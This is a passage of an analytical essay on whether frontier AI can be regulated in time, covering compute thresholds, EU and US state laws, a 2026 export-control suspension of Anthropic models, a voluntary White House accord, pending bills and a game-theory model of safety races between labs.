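### Scherer's four obstacles

Scherer also explained why AI might be harder to regulate than the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century. A nuclear plant or a chemical works needs a large site, so a regulator knows where it is and who runs it. He thought AI development could be discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque. Some of these four claims have held up much better than others.

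By "discreet" he meant that development needs little visible infrastructure, since anyone with a personal computer and an internet connection could contribute. That description, like McGinnis's researcher in a garage, no longer fits frontier training, which takes huge data centres. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems. The description still fits people who alter a finished model, and Guha and colleagues point out that further training, better prompts or connections to other software can make a model substantially more capable after its release.

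"Diffuse" development involves people in many places who may have no legal relationship with one another. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that users had modified more than 18,000 times by April 2015. On one day that month, nine people changed it, including people in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. Frontier companies still use software that strangers wrote, but a single company trains and releases the model, so a regulator has somebody to hold responsible.

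The "discrete" parts of an AI system may come from suppliers who never coordinated their designs. This obstacle remains, and may have grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, and that their risks come increasingly from the combination and from the computing power used to run it. Testing one model is therefore not enough to test the product. Scherer thought courts could at least assign blame in such cases, because they have long divided liability among the makers of car parts.

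"Opaque" is the description that has become more accurate since 2016. Scherer was chiefly worried about proprietary code that outsiders could not reverse-engineer. By contrast, he wrote, a car has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics understand how they fit together. He suggested requiring companies to publish their code and specifications, or limiting the liability of those that were more open. Publication would end the secrecy, but even an engineer with full access to a large neural network's weights can't tell from them what the network will do. Developers don't fully understand these networks either, and a disclosure rule can't make them reveal what they don't know.

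Scherer thought AI might become easier to locate. Google had recently paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind, and he reasoned that if computing power proved crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. So far he has been right about the most advanced models. Lawmakers know fairly well who develops them but much less about what they can do, and that second gap is now the stronger part of the argument that lawmakers know too little to regulate AI.

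### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

Guha and colleagues examined four tools that American lawmakers and companies have proposed, and found technical and institutional problems with each.

| Tool | Main technical problem | Main institutional problem |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: developers publish information about a system | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need experts to decide what to ask for and to check the answers |
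| Registration: developers file details with the government | The criteria for who must register may not track danger | Too many filings, evasion, and overlapping agencies |
| Licensing: developers need permission to build or release a system | Standards are hard to write for a model with no fixed use | The agency must grant, monitor and revoke licences, and foreign developers may ignore it |
| Auditing: an outsider checks a system against a standard | Experts do not agree on uniform criteria | No agency is ready to audit, and private auditors may lack independence |

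Much of their evidence comes from other industries. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to report results to a public database, with penalties that can reach thousands of dollars a day. Yet almost 55 percent of trials in one sample broke the rules, and officials were reluctant to punish anybody. The officials understood clinical trials well, so the failure was in enforcement. AI registration could also fail because there are too many models to register. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already held over 120,000 when Guha and colleagues were writing, and they thought that even a small proportion of these could overwhelm a registry.

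Licensing requires the most knowledge. A crash test works because its designers know how cars crash, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know all the model's uses when building it. Developers also update models often, so an agency must decide which changes are large enough to need a new licence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, the first in 1995, which shows that an agency can license AI with a defined use. The FDA has started to approve some future updates in advance, but not updates that extend a device to a different group of patients. Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's methods and timetables would suit frontier models.

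Auditing has a better precedent in the PCAOB, a public board that has inspected the firms that audit companies' accounts in the United States since 2002. Researchers found that its inspections improved the quality of audits, although the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it reviewed for 2022. A regime with that error rate is hardly reassuring as protection against a catastrophe, but it is feasible, because it has changed what auditors do.

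Guha and colleagues do not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. They advise lawmakers to ask first whether a harm is specific to AI. Making a bioweapon, for instance, takes materials and a laboratory as well as instructions, so governments could inspect the laboratories that synthesise dangerous viruses, which requires hardly any knowledge of AI. In their appendix, they found that Wikipedia offered pointers to pandemic pathogens substantially similar to those a chatbot had given, but the comparison used chatbots from 2023 and is weak evidence about current models. Controls on laboratories would be useful whether or not current models offer more than Wikipedia does.

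### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Lawmakers who can't measure danger directly often use training compute as a substitute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. A compute threshold is easy to state, and a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins.

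The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose a model needs $C_0$ FLOP today, and that algorithms become $r$ times more efficient each year. After $t$ years the same capability needs

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}.$$

Suppose a model is trained with compute right at the threshold, so $C_0 = 10^{26}$ FLOP. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a developer can match it two years later with $10^{26}/9$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If they become six times more efficient each year, the developer needs $10^{26}/36$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The new model is just as capable and presumably just as dangerous, but the rule doesn't cover it.

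Nobody knows $r$ very precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. That is a reduction of about 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about four times a year. Six times a year is slightly above the paper's range, so it is a pessimistic case. Within that range, the computation needed after two years could vary eightfold, from $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ to $3.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

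Even these figures measure only how well models predict text, so they have the same weakness as perplexity. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also found that much of the past gain came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, so small models had improved far more slowly. If that continues, a developer with a modest budget will escape the threshold later than the simple formula predicts.

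A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As computing power gets cheaper, ordinary models far from the frontier will eventually pass $10^{26}$ FLOP. To address this, California's legislators amended SB 1047 to cover only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. The amendment reduced the burden on ordinary developers, but the bill still didn't cover capable models that take less computation.

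How much this matters depends on the rule's aim. Frontier developers usually use efficiency gains to build better models, so they stay above the threshold, and a rule meant to make the most capable models of the day visible would still cover them. A rule meant to keep a fixed dangerous ability under supervision would miss more cases as companies behind the frontier learned to reproduce that ability while staying below the threshold.

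### Letting an agency move the threshold

The simplest fix is to let an agency change the threshold. If the agency updated it every year to match the true rate of progress, the same capability would fall below the threshold by at most a factor of three before each update, or six in the pessimistic case. Over two years without an update, those factors would be nine and thirty-six.

This repair shortens the lag but leaves most of the knowledge problem unsolved. The agency still has to estimate $r$ and find out whether models just below the threshold are dangerous. It could test a sample of them, which requires expert staff but no new statute. Guha and colleagues expect that regulators would have to keep lowering such thresholds. Each cut brings in more models, most of them probably harmless, until the agency has too many to handle, like an overloaded registry. Companies may also design models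 to stay just below the threshold. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just below the limit.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as whole companies. The rules would cover a company if, for example, its annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, passed a certain amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as whole companies, partly because their products change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

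Regulating companies according to their total spending is a good answer to much of the knowledge objection. A regulator can find out what a company spends without understanding its models, and a large developer can't escape the rules by training one model more efficiently while its total spending stays high. The regulator can also look at risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as how the company guards its algorithmic secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. It would have only five to ten American firms to supervise, so it would have few registrations to handle.

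An entity-based rule misses the small company in the worked example that reproduces a dangerous ability for a fraction of the original cost. Lowering the spending threshold would eventually bring back the problem of having too many companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses still have a role, so a government could supervise the big companies closely and keep a separate testing rule for everyone else.

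They leave open what the covered companies should have to do. A regulator would need to know far more to enforce a duty to prove that a model is safe than a duty to disclose safety procedures. They suggest that the main purpose of regulation for now is to help policymakers and the public understand how large the risks are. Lawmakers can pass a law with that purpose before they know the size of the risks themselves, so it offers a partial way out of Collingridge's dilemma.

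### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes moving the technical work out of government. Governments would decide what regulation must achieve and license private regulators to achieve it. The regulators would compete for the business of AI companies, which would have to buy services from one of them. This differs from self-regulation because the companies would not choose the targets and the government would regulate the regulators.

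Part of the case is about money. The US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in 2017 and estimated that it provided 83 percent of the funding for computer science research, evidently meaning public funding. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development that year. Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, argued that governments would not match the private sector's talent and should instead create a market that pays talented people to invent better ways of regulating.

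Competition could also make regulators lenient, because a company would like to buy the easiest approval. Suppose a private regulator can earn an extra amount $F$ by passing unsafe systems, the government detects this with probability $q$, and the regulator then loses a licence worth $V$. Passing unsafe systems doesn't pay if

$$qV > F.$$

The government no longer has to devise every test, but $q$ depends on how well the government can recognise a bad one. Clark and Hadfield draw lessons from two failures of private or delegated oversight: the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. They find more hopeful precedents in the private certification of medical devices and in Britain's approved regulators of legal services.

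The plan suits harms that people can count. Clark and Hadfield illustrate it with attacks that fool the AI in commercial drones. A government could set a maximum accident rate for drones and check whether each regulator's clients stayed within it. This method doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the government can't wait for one to find out whether companies met the target. It would have to use a substitute, such as results on a hacking test, and would again need to know which results were worrying. Regulatory markets are therefore a better answer to the objection that lawmakers act too slowly than to the objection that they know too little.

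### Whether AI is too broad for one licensing body

In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. Dean Ball, by then a former White House adviser on AI, accepted that leaving developers alone would probably no longer work. But in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he also rejected a licensing agency like the FDA. He argued that the risks of a general-purpose technology are so broad that it is hard to imagine one agency handling them all. He also feared pressure from the industry and its opponents, and called such a regime "too deep a concentration of power".

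The argument about breadth is much weaker against a licence limited to a few named dangers, such as the four in Amodei's June plan. Ball lists cyberattacks, bioweapons and long-range autonomous systems among the most serious risks, and wants federal bodies to test frontier models for dangers to national security. If officials can run useful tests for those risks, they know enough to refuse a licence when a result is bad enough. Ball's worry about political pressure would remain, but it concerns who should have the power to refuse. In the United States, officials lack that power partly for political reasons. The executive order of June 2026 on sharing models with federal evaluators expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, according to Koonin's Hoover Institution paper.

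Ball would prefer a national transparency standard and a network of private organisations that inspect the largest developers to check whether their claims about their safeguards are true. This requires less knowledge than deciding whether the safeguards are good enough, but under Ball's plan that decision would still have to be made, mostly by the developers themselves. The inspectors would also need to be independent of the developers, which Guha and colleagues consider notoriously difficult to ensure.

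Guha and colleagues recommend collecting reports of accidents and other adverse events, as the FDA does for medical devices, so that regulators can learn about dangers as they appear. Such reports are most useful when harms are frequent and small, because the regulator can learn from one harm before the next occurs. For a disaster that could happen only once, the regulator would have to learn from near misses, which companies have obvious reasons not to disclose unless the law requires it.

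## What governments have imposed so far

By December 2026 the European Union and California had binding rules in force for frontier developers, New York's were weeks from taking effect, and the US government had shown that it could take a model away from its users overnight. These actions are evidence against the claim that lawmakers always know too little about AI and act too late. Other parts of the record do seem to fit that claim, with laws that failed to pass, never took effect or missed the technology. Congress has passed narrow laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 against intimate images published without consent, but no general law on AI.

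### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act calls models with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

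The European Commission had no power to enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to judge the regime by its results, because these powers were only four months old in December 2026 and developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

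More than five years passed between the Commission's first proposal and the date when it could enforce duties on models, which is a very long time in AI. Still, the duties aren't obviously out of date, because they require a developer to look for whatever dangers its current models have. Because the wording is so general, companies need guidance on what counts as enough testing. A voluntary code of practice provides some, and a company that doesn't sign it has to show in another way that it complies.

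The EU has had more trouble with its rules for uses of AI. The act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers, and most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and has postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It said it did so because the technical standards were not ready. For example, the act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, but companies need a standard that specifies how accurate it must be and how to measure that. European standards bodies were supposed to write these standards but fell behind.

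This delay is good evidence for the premise that lawmakers know too little. Legislators could state their goals, but they left the details to experts, who couldn't supply them in time. Companies had also lobbied for a postponement because of the cost, so the missing standards may not fully explain the delay. Either way, it counts against Koonin's view that domestic uses of AI are the easy part to regulate, because the EU kept to its timetable for a few frontier developers but missed it for the much larger number of companies that make or use ordinary AI products.

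### The American states

Californian legislators first tried to regulate frontier developers with SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based only on their size and cost. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill's rules did not depend on whether anyone was using a system in a risky setting. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about safety.

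Other states followed. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists the main duties and starting dates in an overview of the American rules. With some details from the laws themselves, they come to this:

| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP; the main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
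| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Independent auditors of AI systems | A framework for auditing, with a state process for validating auditors | Signed September 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | An independent audit of compliance every year | Audits from 2028 |

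California's auditing laws and the Illinois law complement each other. California validates auditors but doesn't oblige anybody to hire one. Illinois requires audits, which are worth little if nobody has checked that the auditors are qualified. Together, the laws address part of the objection from Guha and colleagues that private auditors may lack independence, although the Illinois audits won't begin for more than a year.

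SB 53 and the RAISE Act give no state official the power to block a model. New York's legislature first passed a version that forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that prohibition was removed in negotiations with the governor. The penalties are also small compared with the European ones. California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which a large developer would hardly notice. A fine that small may be enough to make a company file a report, which costs little, but it would not make a company give up a profitable model.

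Colorado is the clearest case of a state that retreated. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, which placed duties on developers and on businesses that used the systems. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a law that mainly requires businesses to tell people when AI helps make decisions about things like jobs and housing. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), but Colorado replaced it before any court had ruled. Local businesses had disliked the law from the start, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause.

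Colorado and the EU both narrowed or delayed their rules for users of high-risk systems, while disclosure rules for frontier developers went ahead. These developers were already writing safety frameworks and testing for dangerous abilities, so lawmakers could require them to publish and maintain what they had. Employers using hiring tools usually had no such practices for a law to build on.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in American states in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This suggests that not all American lawmakers are as slow as Congress. But many of the laws deal with narrow subjects such as faked images, so the count is weak evidence of whether states can control frontier AI.

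### Federal attempts to override the states

Much of the federal government's effort has gone into stopping states from regulating AI. In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a tax and spending bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

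In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to cancel state law. Congress clearly has that authority but has not used it.

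The bill that has come closest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would cover developers that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations and require them to manage risks, report incidents and undergo outside evaluation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years. The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would instead make the federal rules a minimum and leave stronger state laws in force.

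Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He has an interest in the matter, since he plans to reintroduce a frontier safety bill that he withdrew earlier in the year. But his argument is sound if the worry is regulatory lag. A federal law that blocked state AI laws for three years would stop the lawmakers who have acted fastest and leave any correction to Congress.

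Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, answered on the same panel that companies need one set of rules for the whole country. He cited online safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. He also thought small businesses would suffer most from conflicting rules. That complaint is reasonable for AI laws in general, but it applies less to the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on a few very large developers that can afford to comply with all of them.

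### Two orders on testing

Federal policy has left the testing of models voluntary. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House responded by drafting an executive order. The draft would have let developers share a new model with the government for up to 90 days before release, and agencies would have run a clearinghouse for information on weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It expressly ruled out penalties, licences and any requirement for approval.

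Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but did not. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, attributes the change to objections from Silicon Valley, which David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, conveyed by phone in the hours before the ceremony. Trump said he held back because the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. The order would not have required anyone to do anything, so the episode is good evidence that a rule can be politically infeasible even when it is technically simple.

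A weaker order followed in June. It lets developers give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before wider release. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order lets officials learn about a model while its developer can still change it. But developers can decline to take part, and outsiders can't check the standard officials apply.

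On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Lee had concluded on 29 May that federal AI safety regulation was "on indefinite hold".

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The order reached Anthropic on 12 June 2026, days after the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required a licence from the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, before any foreign person could use either model. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signed it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

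The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export wherever it happens. It therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order did not bar American citizens from using the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everybody, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

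The department first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. On 30 June, after eighteen days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public again but gave Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations.

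Negotiation ended the suspension, without a court ruling or a published test. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown that the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" (in export law, the risk that a product reaches people who should not have it). He also announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

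The suspension shows that a government can stop a model quickly. It went further than a ban on sales would have, because Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to the company's best models. That must have hampered some of its work, although the order did not forbid Anthropic to train a successor.

That speed was possible partly because Anthropic obeyed at once, although it disputed the danger. A company more willing to litigate might have asked a court to suspend the order. Officials also used a power over exports, so a developer that could reliably exclude foreigners might have kept serving Americans.

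The episode looks much worse as an example of how to regulate. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, pointed out that the Commerce Department had never explained the controls. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and other developers could not learn from the case what would get their own models suspended. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, a designation it generally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic had sued. Without published criteria, outsiders had no good way to rule out that the June order was retaliation, though the dispute does not show that it was.

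Once the government had shut down one company's model overnight, its requests to other companies hardly felt voluntary. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to, and warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Altman did not object to long safety tests, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

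The US government has therefore shown that it can stop a release, but it has no settled way of deciding when it should. The European Commission has a procedure that sets out how it may evaluate a model and gives the developer a hearing and an appeal to the courts, but the Commission has had little time to use it. An American law could attach published tests and a right of appeal to a power like Lutnick's, and Amodei's June proposal for an agency was similar.

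### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with Brockman for OpenAI. (An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which fits on one page. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

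1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
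4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Unlike the June testing order, the Accord covers training as well as release. It also commits xAI, which had stayed out of the industry's safety group, to outside assessment. If the companies do what they promised, it will be a real improvement on letting developers check only themselves.

Nobody can force the companies to comply, however. The Accord is neither a statute nor a regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding". It says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. A company that falsely advertised its audits might conceivably face an FTC case for deceiving customers, but it could avoid that by openly leaving the Accord.

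The wording is also easy to satisfy. The auditor has to assess whether the controls operate as intended, and the company decides what is intended, so a developer with weak controls that worked as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor, so each company can choose its own. The reports go to the company's board, and the Accord does not commit companies to sharing them with the government or the public.

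Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares the agreement to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. The White House still relies on promises rather than legal duties, though models have become much more capable in those three years. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, whose report on the risks and opportunities is due in early February 2027.

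### The bills after the November elections

The elections of November 2026 made a federal law more likely, though still far from certain. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

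Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so an AI bill supported by every Democrat would still need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. With every member voting, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

Majorities of that size are possible, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 to protect the states' power to regulate AI. But agreeing that states may write rules is easier than agreeing on the rules. The new majority also has internal disputes. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

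Unpassed bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for a mandatory safety framework for frontier developers, and Tam describes bipartisan bills that would require audits, tests before deployment and ways to shut down a dangerous system. Of these, the revised FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of passing, because it has sponsors from both parties and would mostly write into law what the largest companies have already promised to do.

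The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September, goes much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A court could dissolve a company that broke the rules, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

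Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Sanders's bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the Congress then sitting. The elections improved its chances only slightly, because many Democrats want much milder rules and Trump would almost certainly veto a ban.

Even if the bill passed, its definition would cause trouble. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A developer could plausibly dispute a prosecutor's plausible claim that the frontier models of 2026 already meet that description, and people facing prison are entitled to know in advance what is illegal. The definition's alternative test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment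 of humanity. That is closer to what the sponsors fear, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The premise that lawmakers know too little is strongest here, where the rule is most ambitious.

### The measures sorted by aim

Most rules governments have enacted for frontier developers make their work more visible. Far fewer could stop a model, and none in force is meant to slow AI development as such.

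| Aim | Binding and in force | Enacted but not yet in effect | Voluntary or only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make development visible | SB 53; the AI Act's documentation and incident reports | RAISE Act; Illinois audits | June testing order; FRONTIER Act |
| Make AI safer | The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | White House Accord |
| Slow development | None directed at AI itself | None | The waiting periods that Amodei proposes |
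| Stop development or release | The Commission's power to recall a model; US export licensing | None | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

Governments can use the two powers to stop something to restrict a model's availability, but not to prevent a company from training the next one. Pressure to slow down may come from voters instead. In November, Americans passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, largely because of concern about electricity, water and local disruption. If such restrictions spread, they could delay the construction that frontier training depends on, although a company can often build somewhere else.

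The premise that lawmakers can't know enough or act soon enough is therefore too strong as a general claim. California had a disclosure law in force about two years after SB 1047 was introduced, and it managed this by asking developers for information they already had. Lawmakers did much worse when somebody had to specify how safe a system must be, as the missing European standards show. Lutnick's order was fast because it set no standard, but Anthropic therefore could not know what would satisfy him.

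## Why competition discourages restraint

No rule in force is meant to slow frontier developers, so for now any slowdown would have to come from the companies. The competition premise of the impracticality argument is that they won't slow down. People often call the result of such competition a race to the bottom. One company spends less on safety to move faster, its rivals do the same to keep up, and they all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

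Competition doesn't discourage restraint in every industry. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them, which keeps minimum safety standards at a level most people accept. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

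### A game with two labs

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows the kind of race that Dasdan describes. Nobody has measured the real numbers. Two labs are racing to build the same system, and each chooses to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100, or nothing if the winner causes a disaster. A careful winner causes one 5 percent of the time, and a fast winner 25 percent of the time. If both labs make the same choice, each wins half the time; otherwise, the fast lab wins 80 percent of the time.

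A lab's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that no disaster follows, times 100. A fast lab with a careful rival therefore gets $0.8 \times 0.75 \times 100 = 60$, and the careful rival gets $0.2 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 19$. The payoffs to one lab are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| Lab is fast | 60 | 37.5 |

Going fast is the better choice in both columns, so both labs go fast and get 37.5 each. If both had been careful, they would have got 47.5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though both labs know that a fast winner is five times as likely to cause a disaster.

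Each lab would gain 10 from a rule that made both careful, so a lab that races may still sincerely want regulation. But a large company might also ask for regulation to burden its smaller rivals, so we can't tell a company's motive from the request alone.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a regulator fines labs for going fast. The expected penalty $F$ is the fine times the chance of detection, and it lowers both numbers in the bottom row by $F$. If $F$ is above 12.5, a lab does better to be careful when its rival is careful, because $60 - F$ is then less than 47.5. If $F$ is above 18.5, being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does.

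Between 12.5 and 18.5, both outcomes are stable. Two careful labs will stay careful and two fast labs will stay fast, so a lab's choice depends on what it expects of its rival. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability $p$, it should be careful when

$$p > \frac{18.5 - F}{6}.$$

With a penalty of 13, a lab has to be about 92 percent sure that its rival will show restraint for its own restraint to be worthwhile, but with a penalty of 18 it only has to be 8 percent sure. A modest penalty can therefore work well between labs that trust each other but fail between labs that don't.

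If the regulator catches a fast lab only 25 percent of the time, the fine has to exceed 74, almost three-quarters of the prize, to make being careful the best choice in every case. California's maximum fine for a frontier developer is far below that, and even the European Union's is probably small compared with the value of leading the industry. With a 90 percent chance of detection, the necessary fine falls to about 21, but reaching that chance depends on whether outsiders can see what a lab is training. A power to block a model can deter more than a fine because the lab could lose the prize itself.

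### If a disaster would also hurt the labs

So far, the winner has lost only its prize in a disaster. We now remove the penalty and assume that each lab also loses $L$ in any disaster, whichever lab caused it. The chance of a disaster is 5 percent if both labs are careful, 21 percent if one is fast ($0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.05$) and 25 percent if both are fast.

Careful is the best reply to a careful rival when

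$$47.5 - 0.05L > 60 - 0.21L,$$

which means that $L$ is above about 78. It is the best reply to a fast rival when

$$19 - 0.21L > 37.5 - 0.25L,$$

which means that $L$ is above 462.5.

These thresholds are far apart because slowing down does much less good when the rival is fast. If the rival is careful, a lab that slows down cuts the chance of disaster from 21 to 5 percent. If the rival is fast, it cuts the chance only from 25 to 21 percent, because the rival will probably win anyway. A lab would slow down alone only if it valued avoiding a disaster at more than four and a half times the prize.

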